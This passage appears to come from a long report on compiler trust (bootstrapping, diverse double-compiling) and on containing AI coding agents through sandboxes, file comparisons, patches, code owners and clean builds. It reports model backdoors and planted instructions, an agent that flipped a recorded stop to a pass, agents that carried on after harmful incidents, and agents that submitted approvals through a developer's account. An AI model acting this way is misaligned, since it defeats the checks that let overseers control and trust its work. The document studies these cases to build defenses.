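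Guix has gone furthest in replacing them. In September 2018, its starting binaries still totaled about 250 MB, including GCC and the standard C library. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) called auditing them next to impossible. A change in 2019 removed about 120 MB by replacing GCC, the C library and the programs that work with them with Mes and a few related tools.

In April 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 steps in the distribution's package graph now led back to a 357-byte program. This program converts text into the bytes of another program. Its source lists each of its bytes as text, with comments, so a person can compare the source with the binary by hand. Guix's manual therefore counts the binary as source.

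The seed builds a series of simple tools, each accepting a more convenient form of source than the last. These lead to M2-Planet, a basic C compiler that builds Mes. Mes compiles TinyCC, TinyCC compiles an old version of GCC, and the old GCC leads to the current one. The old version is needed because modern GCC is written in C++, which the earlier compilers cannot handle.

The news site LWN titled its 2023 report *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap*. The bootstrap was not entirely from source because Guix still used a prebuilt copy of Guile, an interpreter for the Scheme language, to direct the builds. The 357 bytes that the compilers started from were therefore not the only binary code on the machine at the time.

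Relying on old software is another drawback. According to Reproducible Builds, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes, pointed out in October 2025 that its route to a modern system depends on GCC 2.95.3 and version 2.2.5 of the C library. Both are decades old, and somebody has to keep them working and review their source, because a fault in an early tool could affect everything built after it.

The same approach works for other languages. The OCaml compiler needs a binary of itself to build, and *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes Camlboot, a project that removes this dependence. Camlboot uses a stack of simple new implementations rather than working back through old releases, and its developers check the result with diverse compilation.

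### Starting from the shell

Laurent Huberdeau's 2026 master's thesis at the Université de Montréal, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, proposes a different starting point, the POSIX shell. A shell is the program that reads the commands people type in a terminal, and POSIX is a standard that many shells follow. Almost every computer used for programming already has one.

Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, comes in two versions. The first translates C into human-readable shell commands. It is written in C, so it can translate its own source into a C compiler that is a readable shell script. This script builds the second version, which produces ordinary programs for x86 processors and can compile TinyCC. TinyCC is then used to bootstrap GCC, as in Guix.

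This route has fewer steps than Guix's because it starts with a more capable tool, and it does not need a different seed for each type of processor. Huberdeau wrote in February 2026 that pnut could build TinyCC and that he was still packaging the steps so that others could reproduce his results. *Pnut everywhere*, NLnet's description of a grant that began in April, states that the project has shown that the route from the shell to GCC is viable.

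In January 2026, a participant in Guix's IRC channel objected that the method is circular because every POSIX shell he knew of is written in C, so a C compiler must already have built the shell that runs the script (*IRC channel logs*, 2026). Huberdeau replied that different people have developed many shells independently. A tester can start from several of them and compare the results, which applies the idea of DDC to shells.

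His answer works if the shells do not share a compromise. They could share one if the same compiler built them all, so it would be better to use shells built by different compilers on different systems. Huberdeau also acknowledged that starting from a shell is slow. He suggested using pnut to check other compilers, and said it could already reproduce the TinyCC binary of live-bootstrap, another project that builds its tools from a small seed.

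### What users still have to trust

| | DDC | Bootstrappable build |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A check on an existing compiler binary | A new compiler binary |
| Starting programs | A second compiler without the same compromise | A small seed, or a shell, and whatever directs the build |
| Source that people must review | The compiler's and its parent's | Every tool's, from the seed to the final compiler |
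| Other build tools | Any that both sides of the comparison share | Any that the project does not build from source |
| Operating system and processor | Those used for the test | Those used for the build |

A bootstrapped compiler makes a good trusted compiler for DDC because its whole history is available as source. Developers could then keep distributing the faster binary they normally use, and anyone who doubted it could test it with DDC.

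Both remedies should cover more than the compiler, because Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that other build tools can pass on a compromise too. With Wheeler's method, a tester can treat the assembler, the linker and even the whole operating system as part of the compiler under test, and rebuild all of them from source on a separate, trusted system. This takes much more work than testing a compiler alone. For a bootstrappable build, the equivalent precaution is to keep every ready-made tool out of the starting set, or to repeat the build with different ready-made tools.

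In its February 2026 report, Reproducible Builds describes a newer proposal, from a paper by Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus, to run the compiler inside a special virtual machine. The machine produces the compiled program and a cryptographic proof that the stated compiler compiled the stated source. Users could check the proof without repeating the build. They would still need DDC or a bootstrappable build to check the compiler, because the proof would be equally valid for a compromised one.

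Hardware is the hardest part to verify. These methods all run on processors, and a sabotaged processor could alter the results. DDC could in principle test hardware too, but it needs a simple way to check that two things are identical, as there is for files. Comparing a finished chip with its design may require special microscopes or X-rays. Chip designers also often cannot inspect the whole design, because some component suppliers forbid it. A tester can reduce the risk by running DDC on several types of processor from different manufacturers, since an attacker would then have to sabotage all of them to give the same wrong answer.

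## Whether the compiler checks apply to the AI agent itself

A compiler turns source code into a program, and a coding agent turns a request into source code. If the two were similar enough, people could review the request instead of the code, and a test like diverse double-compiling (DDC) could show whether somebody had tampered with the agent. The comparison is common in research. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of work on language models and compilers, calls a model that writes code from a description "the ultimate compiler front-end".

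### The specification as source

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the strongest case for the comparison. Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, then asked Claude Code to implement it as a single Python file. He gave the resulting agent the same specification and the same one-line prompt, and it wrote a second agent. He checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification.

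A new compiler passes a similar milestone when it can compile its own source. Monperrus concludes that a team should keep the specification, and that the generated code is a build product the team can discard and regenerate. Reviewers would read the specification, which takes about five minutes, and teams could leave the generated files out of version control.

He also recognises a danger like the trusting-trust attack. A compromise in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could affect every program the model writes, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. He proposes pinning the model's version, running the agent in a controlled CI environment and logging everything it does.

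The experiment is weaker than a compiler bootstrap in two ways. A compiler that compiles itself can reproduce its own binary exactly, but the two agents only had to satisfy the same specification. Monperrus advises treating anything a specification leaves out as intentionally undefined, so two valid programs could behave differently in those cases. Both agents also rely on a language model to write the code. The experiment regenerated only the program around that model, so it could not remove a compromise in the model's weights.

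### How far a run can be repeated

Pinning a model does not guarantee the same output. Models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose each one. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one prompt, sent to a model 1,000 times at this setting, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

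The cause was how the server grouped calculations. Group size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. On a public service, group size depends on how many other people are using the service. After the researchers made the calculations independent of group size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the change increased the time for a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%, and its software can also repeat a run at higher temperatures.

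A team that runs its own model can therefore make it repeatable. With a hosted model, repeatability depends on what the provider allows. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5 has a fixed name, but the service rejects any temperature other than the default. It also leaves reasoning out of responses unless the developer asks for a summary. The team's log will record what the agent read, wrote and ran, but repeating the prompts may well produce different code.

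Such a log is still useful, for example for checking whether the agent read a page containing planted instructions. It resembles a provenance attestation more than a reproducible build, because it records where the code came from but outsiders can't confirm that record by repeating the run.

### Schneier's comparison with trusting trust

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply Thompson's idea to AI agents more broadly in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They write, "Poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states." If a planted instruction enters an agent's conversation history, a summary of that history may preserve it. Deleting the history removes the instruction, but also the context the agent needs for its work.

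A compromise can also begin in training. An attacker could put text on the web, wait for a developer to include it in a model's training data, and exploit the resulting behaviour years later. Schneier and Raghavan add that further training does not remove such a backdoor.

Their comparison describes well how a compromise can persist, but the harmful text is hidden in a different place. In a trusting-trust attack, the compiler's source is clean. Here the harmful text is in the conversation history or the training data, which makes it more like a bad line in source code that nobody read. A person can read a conversation history but not all of a large model's training data. Retraining the model on the same data would probably reproduce the backdoor, so a rebuild would not expose it.

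### The determinism objection

In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), the security company Trail of Bits rejects the compiler comparison. A compiler can rearrange a program in many ways, but if it changes what the source code means, it has a bug. A request in English has no such fixed meaning. For example, "Fix the authentication bug" does not specify what counts as fixed or which security properties must be preserved.

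Trail of Bits describes a case in which one of its tools crashed on a user's computer. Claude submitted a long pull request that stopped the crash, but the tool then produced no output. The crash had happened because the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which his computer could not handle.

Even a precise request can leave some behavior unspecified. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number, and all three wrote the same program. In C, the result is undefined if the number becomes too large to store, whereas Python produces the larger number. The Python version is arguably correct, since C's rules permit any result in that case. But it would be wrong if the rest of the original program relied on what a particular compiler did at the limit, which the models could not determine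 from the function alone.

Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that critics put too much weight on randomness. A compiler that made some internal choices at random would produce a different binary each time, but every binary would still do what the source specifies. A repeatable model, by contrast, could write the same wrong program every time. He is right that repeatability would not make it safe to leave a model's code unread. People can skip reading a compiler's output because the source has a defined meaning. But reproducible builds and DDC check that output by comparing bytes, so his random compiler would be much harder to check.

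### Specifications with only one right answer

One response to the objection is to write more precise specifications. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that this only moves the programming into another document. Her example is OpenAI's specification for a program called Symphony. The specification contains formulas and passages of near-code, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to implement it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and could not complete a simple test task. This was a single attempt in a less common language, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail.

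In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) accept that the specification becomes a kind of program, and they make it formal. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. A model writes the code and must prove both that the code meets these conditions and that the conditions allow exactly one result for each valid input. A separate program called a verifier checks the proofs.

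Two models implemented the same three specifications in this way. Their programs differed greatly, but all passed the verifier. Here the comparison with a compiler largely holds, because the specification determines every result and nobody has to trust the model.

It does not determine everything, though. After a round of optimisation, one model's program solved a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in 0.13 seconds, while the other's took almost 48 seconds. One verified program crashed on large files. A fault in the verifier could also cause it to accept a wrong program, and the proofs do not cover other files that an agent leaves in the workspace. Most requests to coding agents are much less precise than this.

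### Why two different programs are not a mismatch

In DDC, a difference counts as a mismatch only after the second stage, when an untampered compiler should give identical files. If a developer asks two models to write the formatter tidy, one might write a loop that removes stray spaces and the other might call a library function. A second stage would not make these programs identical, because the request allows many correct programs. Two honest programmers could easily differ in the same way, so the difference is no evidence that either model is compromised. Agreement doesn't prove much either. In Trail of Bits' example, three models all wrote the same program, and none of their responses mentioned very large numbers.

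The developer could instead run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) did this on a large scale in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents. They obtained 48 working programs from one specification and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

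A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it.

This kind of comparison is better at finding accidental mistakes than deliberate sabotage. An attacker can write harmful code that runs only on one unusual input, which a million random tests would probably miss.

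### Scoring code with several models

In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same code. Several models each write a candidate program for the same request. If one of them has been trained to insert harmful code, the others should assign that code a low probability.

For a candidate c with T tokens, the method first calculates its average log probability under another model M:

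L(c, M) = (1/T) × the sum, over all tokens in c, of log P(token | earlier tokens, M)

With n models, the score of the candidate written by model i is the average over the other n − 1 models, with the sign reversed:

score(cᵢ) = −(1/(n − 1)) × the sum of L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) over every model j except i

The candidate with the lowest score wins. In the example below, model B is compromised and adds two harmful tokens to its program. To keep the arithmetic simple, the other two models always give a token the same probability.

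| Candidate | Probability of each ordinary token | Harmful tokens | Score if 10 tokens long | Score if 200 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | Two, each with probability 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.40 | None | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the short program, the two harmful tokens make up a fifth of the text and give B the worst score, so A wins. In the long program, they barely change the average, and B wins because the rest of its code is slightly more conventional.

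McDanel acknowledges that the method works only if the harmful part is fairly large compared with the whole. He did not test it experimentally, so his paper does not show how often it would work. The method seems poorly suited to deferred execution artifacts, which may be one ordinary-looking line in a long change. It would also tend to miss a harmful omission, such as the missing rule that exposed Claude Code's source, because the remaining tokens can all be probable.

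### Shared training data

McDanel's other assumption is that the models have different origins and do not share a hidden weakness. Models from different companies may still learn from much of the same public text. If an attacker's text was in the training data of all three models in the example, A and C might give the harmful tokens a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.01. B would then score 0.69 at either length and win both times.

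There is some evidence that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It lists overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar designs as likely explanations. However, forecasting is a different task from programming.

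Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code directly, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Mixing models helps, but their failures remain far from independent. Training data may not be the only cause of shared failures, since Ron and colleagues traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

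Wheeler's suggestion of using an old compiler for DDC might partly apply to AI agents. A model trained before an attacker published the harmful text could not have learned from it. Older models often write worse code, but in McDanel's method the model would only have to score the candidates. However, it would probably also give worse (higher) scores to benign code that uses newer libraries.

### Checking everything after the agent's text

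The checks apply once the agent's code no longer changes. After the team reviews and commits the code, what remains is an ordinary build from source code that has a defined meaning. The team can make that build reproducible, have someone else repeat it from the reviewed commit, and test the compiler with DDC. These checks work even if the agent would not write the same code again.

The team has to fix the dependencies too. For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three agents to write 100 projects each and include everything needed to reproduce them. On a clean machine, 68.3% ran as delivered, though newer agents would probably do better. Most failures came from errors in the code rather than missing packages.

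The projects listed an average of three packages but used about 37 when they ran. Much of that gap is normal, but the team has to pin all 37 packages.

The need for a fixed text is also a reason to commit generated code to version control, rather than leave it out as Monperrus suggests, at least when the specification is in ordinary English. Regenerating the program could produce different code that nobody has read. If the team commits the code, later builds can start from the reviewed version without running the model again.

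## Limiting what runs to what was reviewed

An agent's session may leave behind files other than the code that the team commits, and the developer's tools can run those files too. Software companies and researchers have published measures that apply at five points between the agent's first write and the finished program.

### Blocking writes to files that run automatically

Preventing an agent from writing a hook also prevents that hook from running later. Anthropic's sandbox runtime runs all of Claude Code inside a sandbox and, by default, blocks writes to several places at the top of the project. According to Anthropic, these include Git's hooks directory, Git's settings, the list of local tool servers and the files that a terminal loads at startup. If one rule allows writes to a location and another forbids them, the runtime blocks them.

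Codex similarly keeps Git's directory and its own settings folder read-only, even inside a workspace that the agent can otherwise change, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule for the agent software's configuration files. The agent should not be able to change them, wherever they are stored, even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them herself. NVIDIA also advises against reusing past approvals, because approval of a legitimate change could later let through a harmful change to the same file.

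The restriction should cover everything the agent software starts. Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox, but it confines only the commands the agent runs, so file-editing tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. NVIDIA finds this arrangement common and wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because an application can check a command before starting it but cannot control the programs that the command starts.

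These limits also block some legitimate requests, such as setting up a formatting hook. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes left important files exposed. Others blocked tests or builds, and repeated requests to rerun commands without protection pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Public reports can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a narrow restriction is better than a broad one if users would disable the broad one.

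On Linux, Anthropic's runtime builds most of its list of blocked locations at launch, so the list does not cover repositories that the agent creates or clones during the session. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers new repositories too. On both systems, the agent can still write to source code and build files because it needs them for its work. On Linux, Anthropic's advice to review writable locations after an unattended run therefore extends to anything created during the session.

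### Comparing all files before and after the session

To review everything an agent wrote, the developer needs a complete list of changes, but Git leaves out hooks and ignored files. A separate program can record every file before and after the session and report the differences.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this list. Among the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. About 29% involved system files or the user's own files outside the project, so a comparison limited to the project folder could miss them.

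In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a check of this kind on nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including Python programs, books and the paper itself. A main agent gave tasks to helper agents, and each task listed the files the helper could change. Before each round of work, the main agent recorded the location, size and modification time of every file in the project's main folder. After each group of tasks, it made a new record and compared the two. If a file that no task listed had changed, the work was supposed to stop.

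The main agent flagged 11 of 247 checks.

| Source of the unlisted change | Checks flagged | Times the check stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud-sync program | 6 | 3 |
| The main agent, acting on the researchers' requests or permission | 3 | 0 |
| A checking command that rebuilt files its task had not listed | 1 | 0 |
| A helper agent's unrequested syntax check, which left cached compiled files | 1 | 1 |

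The check's clearest success was finding the cached files, which a later run could have reused and which would not normally appear in a diff. The work then stopped, and the researchers approved deleting the files.

The main weakness was that an agent both ran the check and judged the result. In one case, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. The agent also recorded some other unlisted changes as clean. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the comparison and impose a stop that the agent cannot override, but they have not tested this. Their study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many unwanted changes the check prevented.

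Abdo and Brom also suggest comparing file hashes instead of sizes and modification times. One false alarm occurred because the sync program moved back the modification times of two scripts whose sizes had not changed. Comparing hashes would ignore changes that affect only a file's date. They cite a benchmark by Qu and colleagues that already uses hashes to detect when agents act outside a request.

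Someone still has to read the list and decide which changes are acceptable. The check in this study also missed changes outside one folder. Because it compared files with their state at the start of the round, it could miss a second change to a file that an earlier task had been allowed to edit.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that does the comparison instead of the agent. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and needed less input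 from the user.

### Moving only the reviewed patch to a clean copy

A team can also take only the changes it wants from the agent's workspace. One way to do this is with a patch, a file that records a set of changes so that someone can apply them to another copy of the project. OpenAI recommends working with patches rather than letting Codex edit tracked files directly. It also advises starting with no uncommitted changes, so that the agent's work is easy to separate and undo.

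GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on GitHub's CI service, use patches automatically. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read the project's data on GitHub but can only queue its updates. After the agent exits, other software checks the queue and can, for example, limit the number of pull requests and remove secrets from the text.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how the code then reaches a pull request:

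1. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch.
2. A separate job fetches a fresh copy of the project.
3. The job applies the patch to a new branch.
4. It pushes the branch and opens a PR, which by default does not start any CI workflows.

The patch contains only committed changes, so hooks in Git's own directory, uncommitted caches and libraries installed during the session stay behind. The extra step can cause delays because, if other people have changed the same lines in the meantime, the job bases the PR on the older version of the project and leaves a person to resolve the conflict.

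Docker's clone mode, described earlier, provides a similar separation on a developer's own machine. The drawback is that the agent's edits appear in her own copy only after she fetches the agent's branch and checks it out or merges it, as Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* explains. The agent can still read her original project, including Git-ignored files that may hold passwords, so Docker advises storing secrets elsewhere.

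A clean copy does not filter the patch itself, which may include a new build command or CI workflow. By default, GitHub's system therefore refuses patches that change dependency lists, CI files, agent instructions, tracked folders of hook scripts or any top-level folder whose name begins with a dot. A team can instead allow particular files or have the system open an issue asking a person to review and apply the patch.

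The default would block many ordinary features, since adding a library means editing a dependency list. A general list also can't include every build tool, so a team should compare it with the files its own project runs. GitHub lets teams leave generated files out of the patch. This suits build output, which a later build can recreate from the source.

### Requiring named reviewers for build and CI files

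Projects sometimes need to change their build and CI files, so a permanent ban on changes would not work. GitHub's code owners feature lets a project name the people responsible for particular files or folders, and GitHub requests a review from them when a PR changes one of those files. GitHub's *About code owners* says their approval is compulsory only if an administrator requires it. GitHub's *Secure use reference* recommends naming owners for CI workflow files. It makes sense to do the same for build files, install settings and any scripts that hooks call.

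GitHub reads the ownership rules from the branch that the PR would change, so a PR cannot loosen the rules for its own review. But once merged, it could loosen them for later PRs, so the file that contains the rules needs an owner too.

GitHub skips any line of the rules with invalid syntax, which could leave a build file without the owner that the team intended. The page for the rules file highlights these errors, so checking it after each edit can catch them. Only the last matching rule applies to a file, and if that rule names several owners, any one of them can approve the change.

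Changes must wait for particular people, who may receive many requests if the file changes often. The rule does direct attention to build and CI files, which the studies of review rates suggest reviewers often overlook. But GitHub can confirm only that an owner's account approved the change. At Manji's company, agents had submitted approvals through his account, so an agent should not have access to an account whose approval counts.

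CI workflows may also start before the owner has looked at the change. By default, when Copilot opens a PR or adds to one, GitHub waits for a person to approve the workflows before running them. It tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files before approving. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting delays test results and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. Skipping it is easier to justify if the workflows have no access to secrets and run on single-use machines.

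### Building in a separate, disposable environment

Reviewed source can still produce the wrong program if the build picks up something left over from earlier work. A disposable environment prevents this because it exists for only one build. The team creates it from a known starting point, builds the approved commit, copies out the result and deletes the environment.

NVIDIA gives similar advice for agents' sandboxes, suggesting either a new one for each task or a longer-lived one that is rebuilt on a schedule, such as weekly. A weekly rebuild limits how much accumulates, but anything left behind on Monday could still affect Thursday's build, so every release build should start in a clean environment.

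Teams that run CI on their own machines have to provide a clean environment for each job themselves. GitHub warns that untrusted code can leave such a machine compromised for later jobs. A team can register a machine for a single job, but if it reuses the hardware, it also needs software to restore a clean environment.

SLSA's Level 3, described earlier, requires this kind of separation between builds. SLSA's *Build* describes the level as suitable for most software releases, but usually requiring significant changes to the build service. The earlier precautions about caches still apply, because a new machine can restore an old result from one.

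Starting fresh takes longer because the machine has to download the tools and libraries again and recompile everything. Running each build in a virtual machine also adds some overhead. According to NVIDIA, this is often modest for coding agents compared with the overhead of calling the language model. It may be more noticeable in a build without an agent. A disposable environment also doesn't protect against harmful code in the approved source or in a pinned library. Hermetic builds, described earlier, can reduce the remaining dependence on undeclared inputs.

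### One change taken through every step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make tidy, a code formatter, replace tabs with spaces. The agent writes the feature and a test, and adds a library to the build file because tidy now has to work out how wide each file's indents should be. To be helpful, it also tries to set up a commit hook that runs the new version. While testing, it builds a wheel in an output folder that Git ignores, then makes one more correction to the source, so the wheel is out of date.

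The feature also has a flaw. It replaces tabs inside quoted text, where they may be part of a program's data.

The table shows what each step does with these items. "Would" marks what a step would do with the hook if the agent had managed to write it.

| Step | Feature's source, with the flaw | Commit hook | Build-file edit | Old wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write restrictions | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
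| File comparison | Listed as expected | Would be flagged | Flagged, then accepted | Flagged |
| Clean copy | Copied | Would be dropped | Copied | Dropped |
| Named reviewers | Ordinary review | Not in the PR | Owner must approve | Not in the PR |
| Disposable build | Built as written | Not present | Used in the build | Rebuilt from the source |

The sandbox stops the agent from installing the hook, and the agent reports the failure. If the developer wants it, she can read the command and install the hook herself.

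She expected changes to the source and the test, so the comparison flags only the build file and the wheel. She accepts the build-file edit because the feature needs the library, and commits it with the source and the test. The patch carries these three files, but not the wheel, to the clean copy. GitHub's default settings would block this patch because it changes the list of dependencies, but her team has allowed changes to the build file and relies on the file's owner to check them.

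The owner confirms that the library is the intended one and that the project pins it by hash, then approves the edit. A new machine builds tidy from the approved commit, so the finished wheel includes the agent's last correction, which the old wheel lacked.

The flaw gets through all five steps. The developer asked for a change to the source, so the sandbox allows the edit and the comparison lists it as an expected change. The patch copies the flaw accurately, and the clean build includes it in the new wheel. NVIDIA's guidance likewise leaves it to the user to deal with inaccurate output from AI tools.

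The agent's test doesn't catch the flaw either, because its sample file has tabs only at the start of lines. A reviewer could find the problem by reading the new code and asking what happens to tabs elsewhere. She could also run tidy on a file with a tab inside quotation marks and see that the quoted text has changed.
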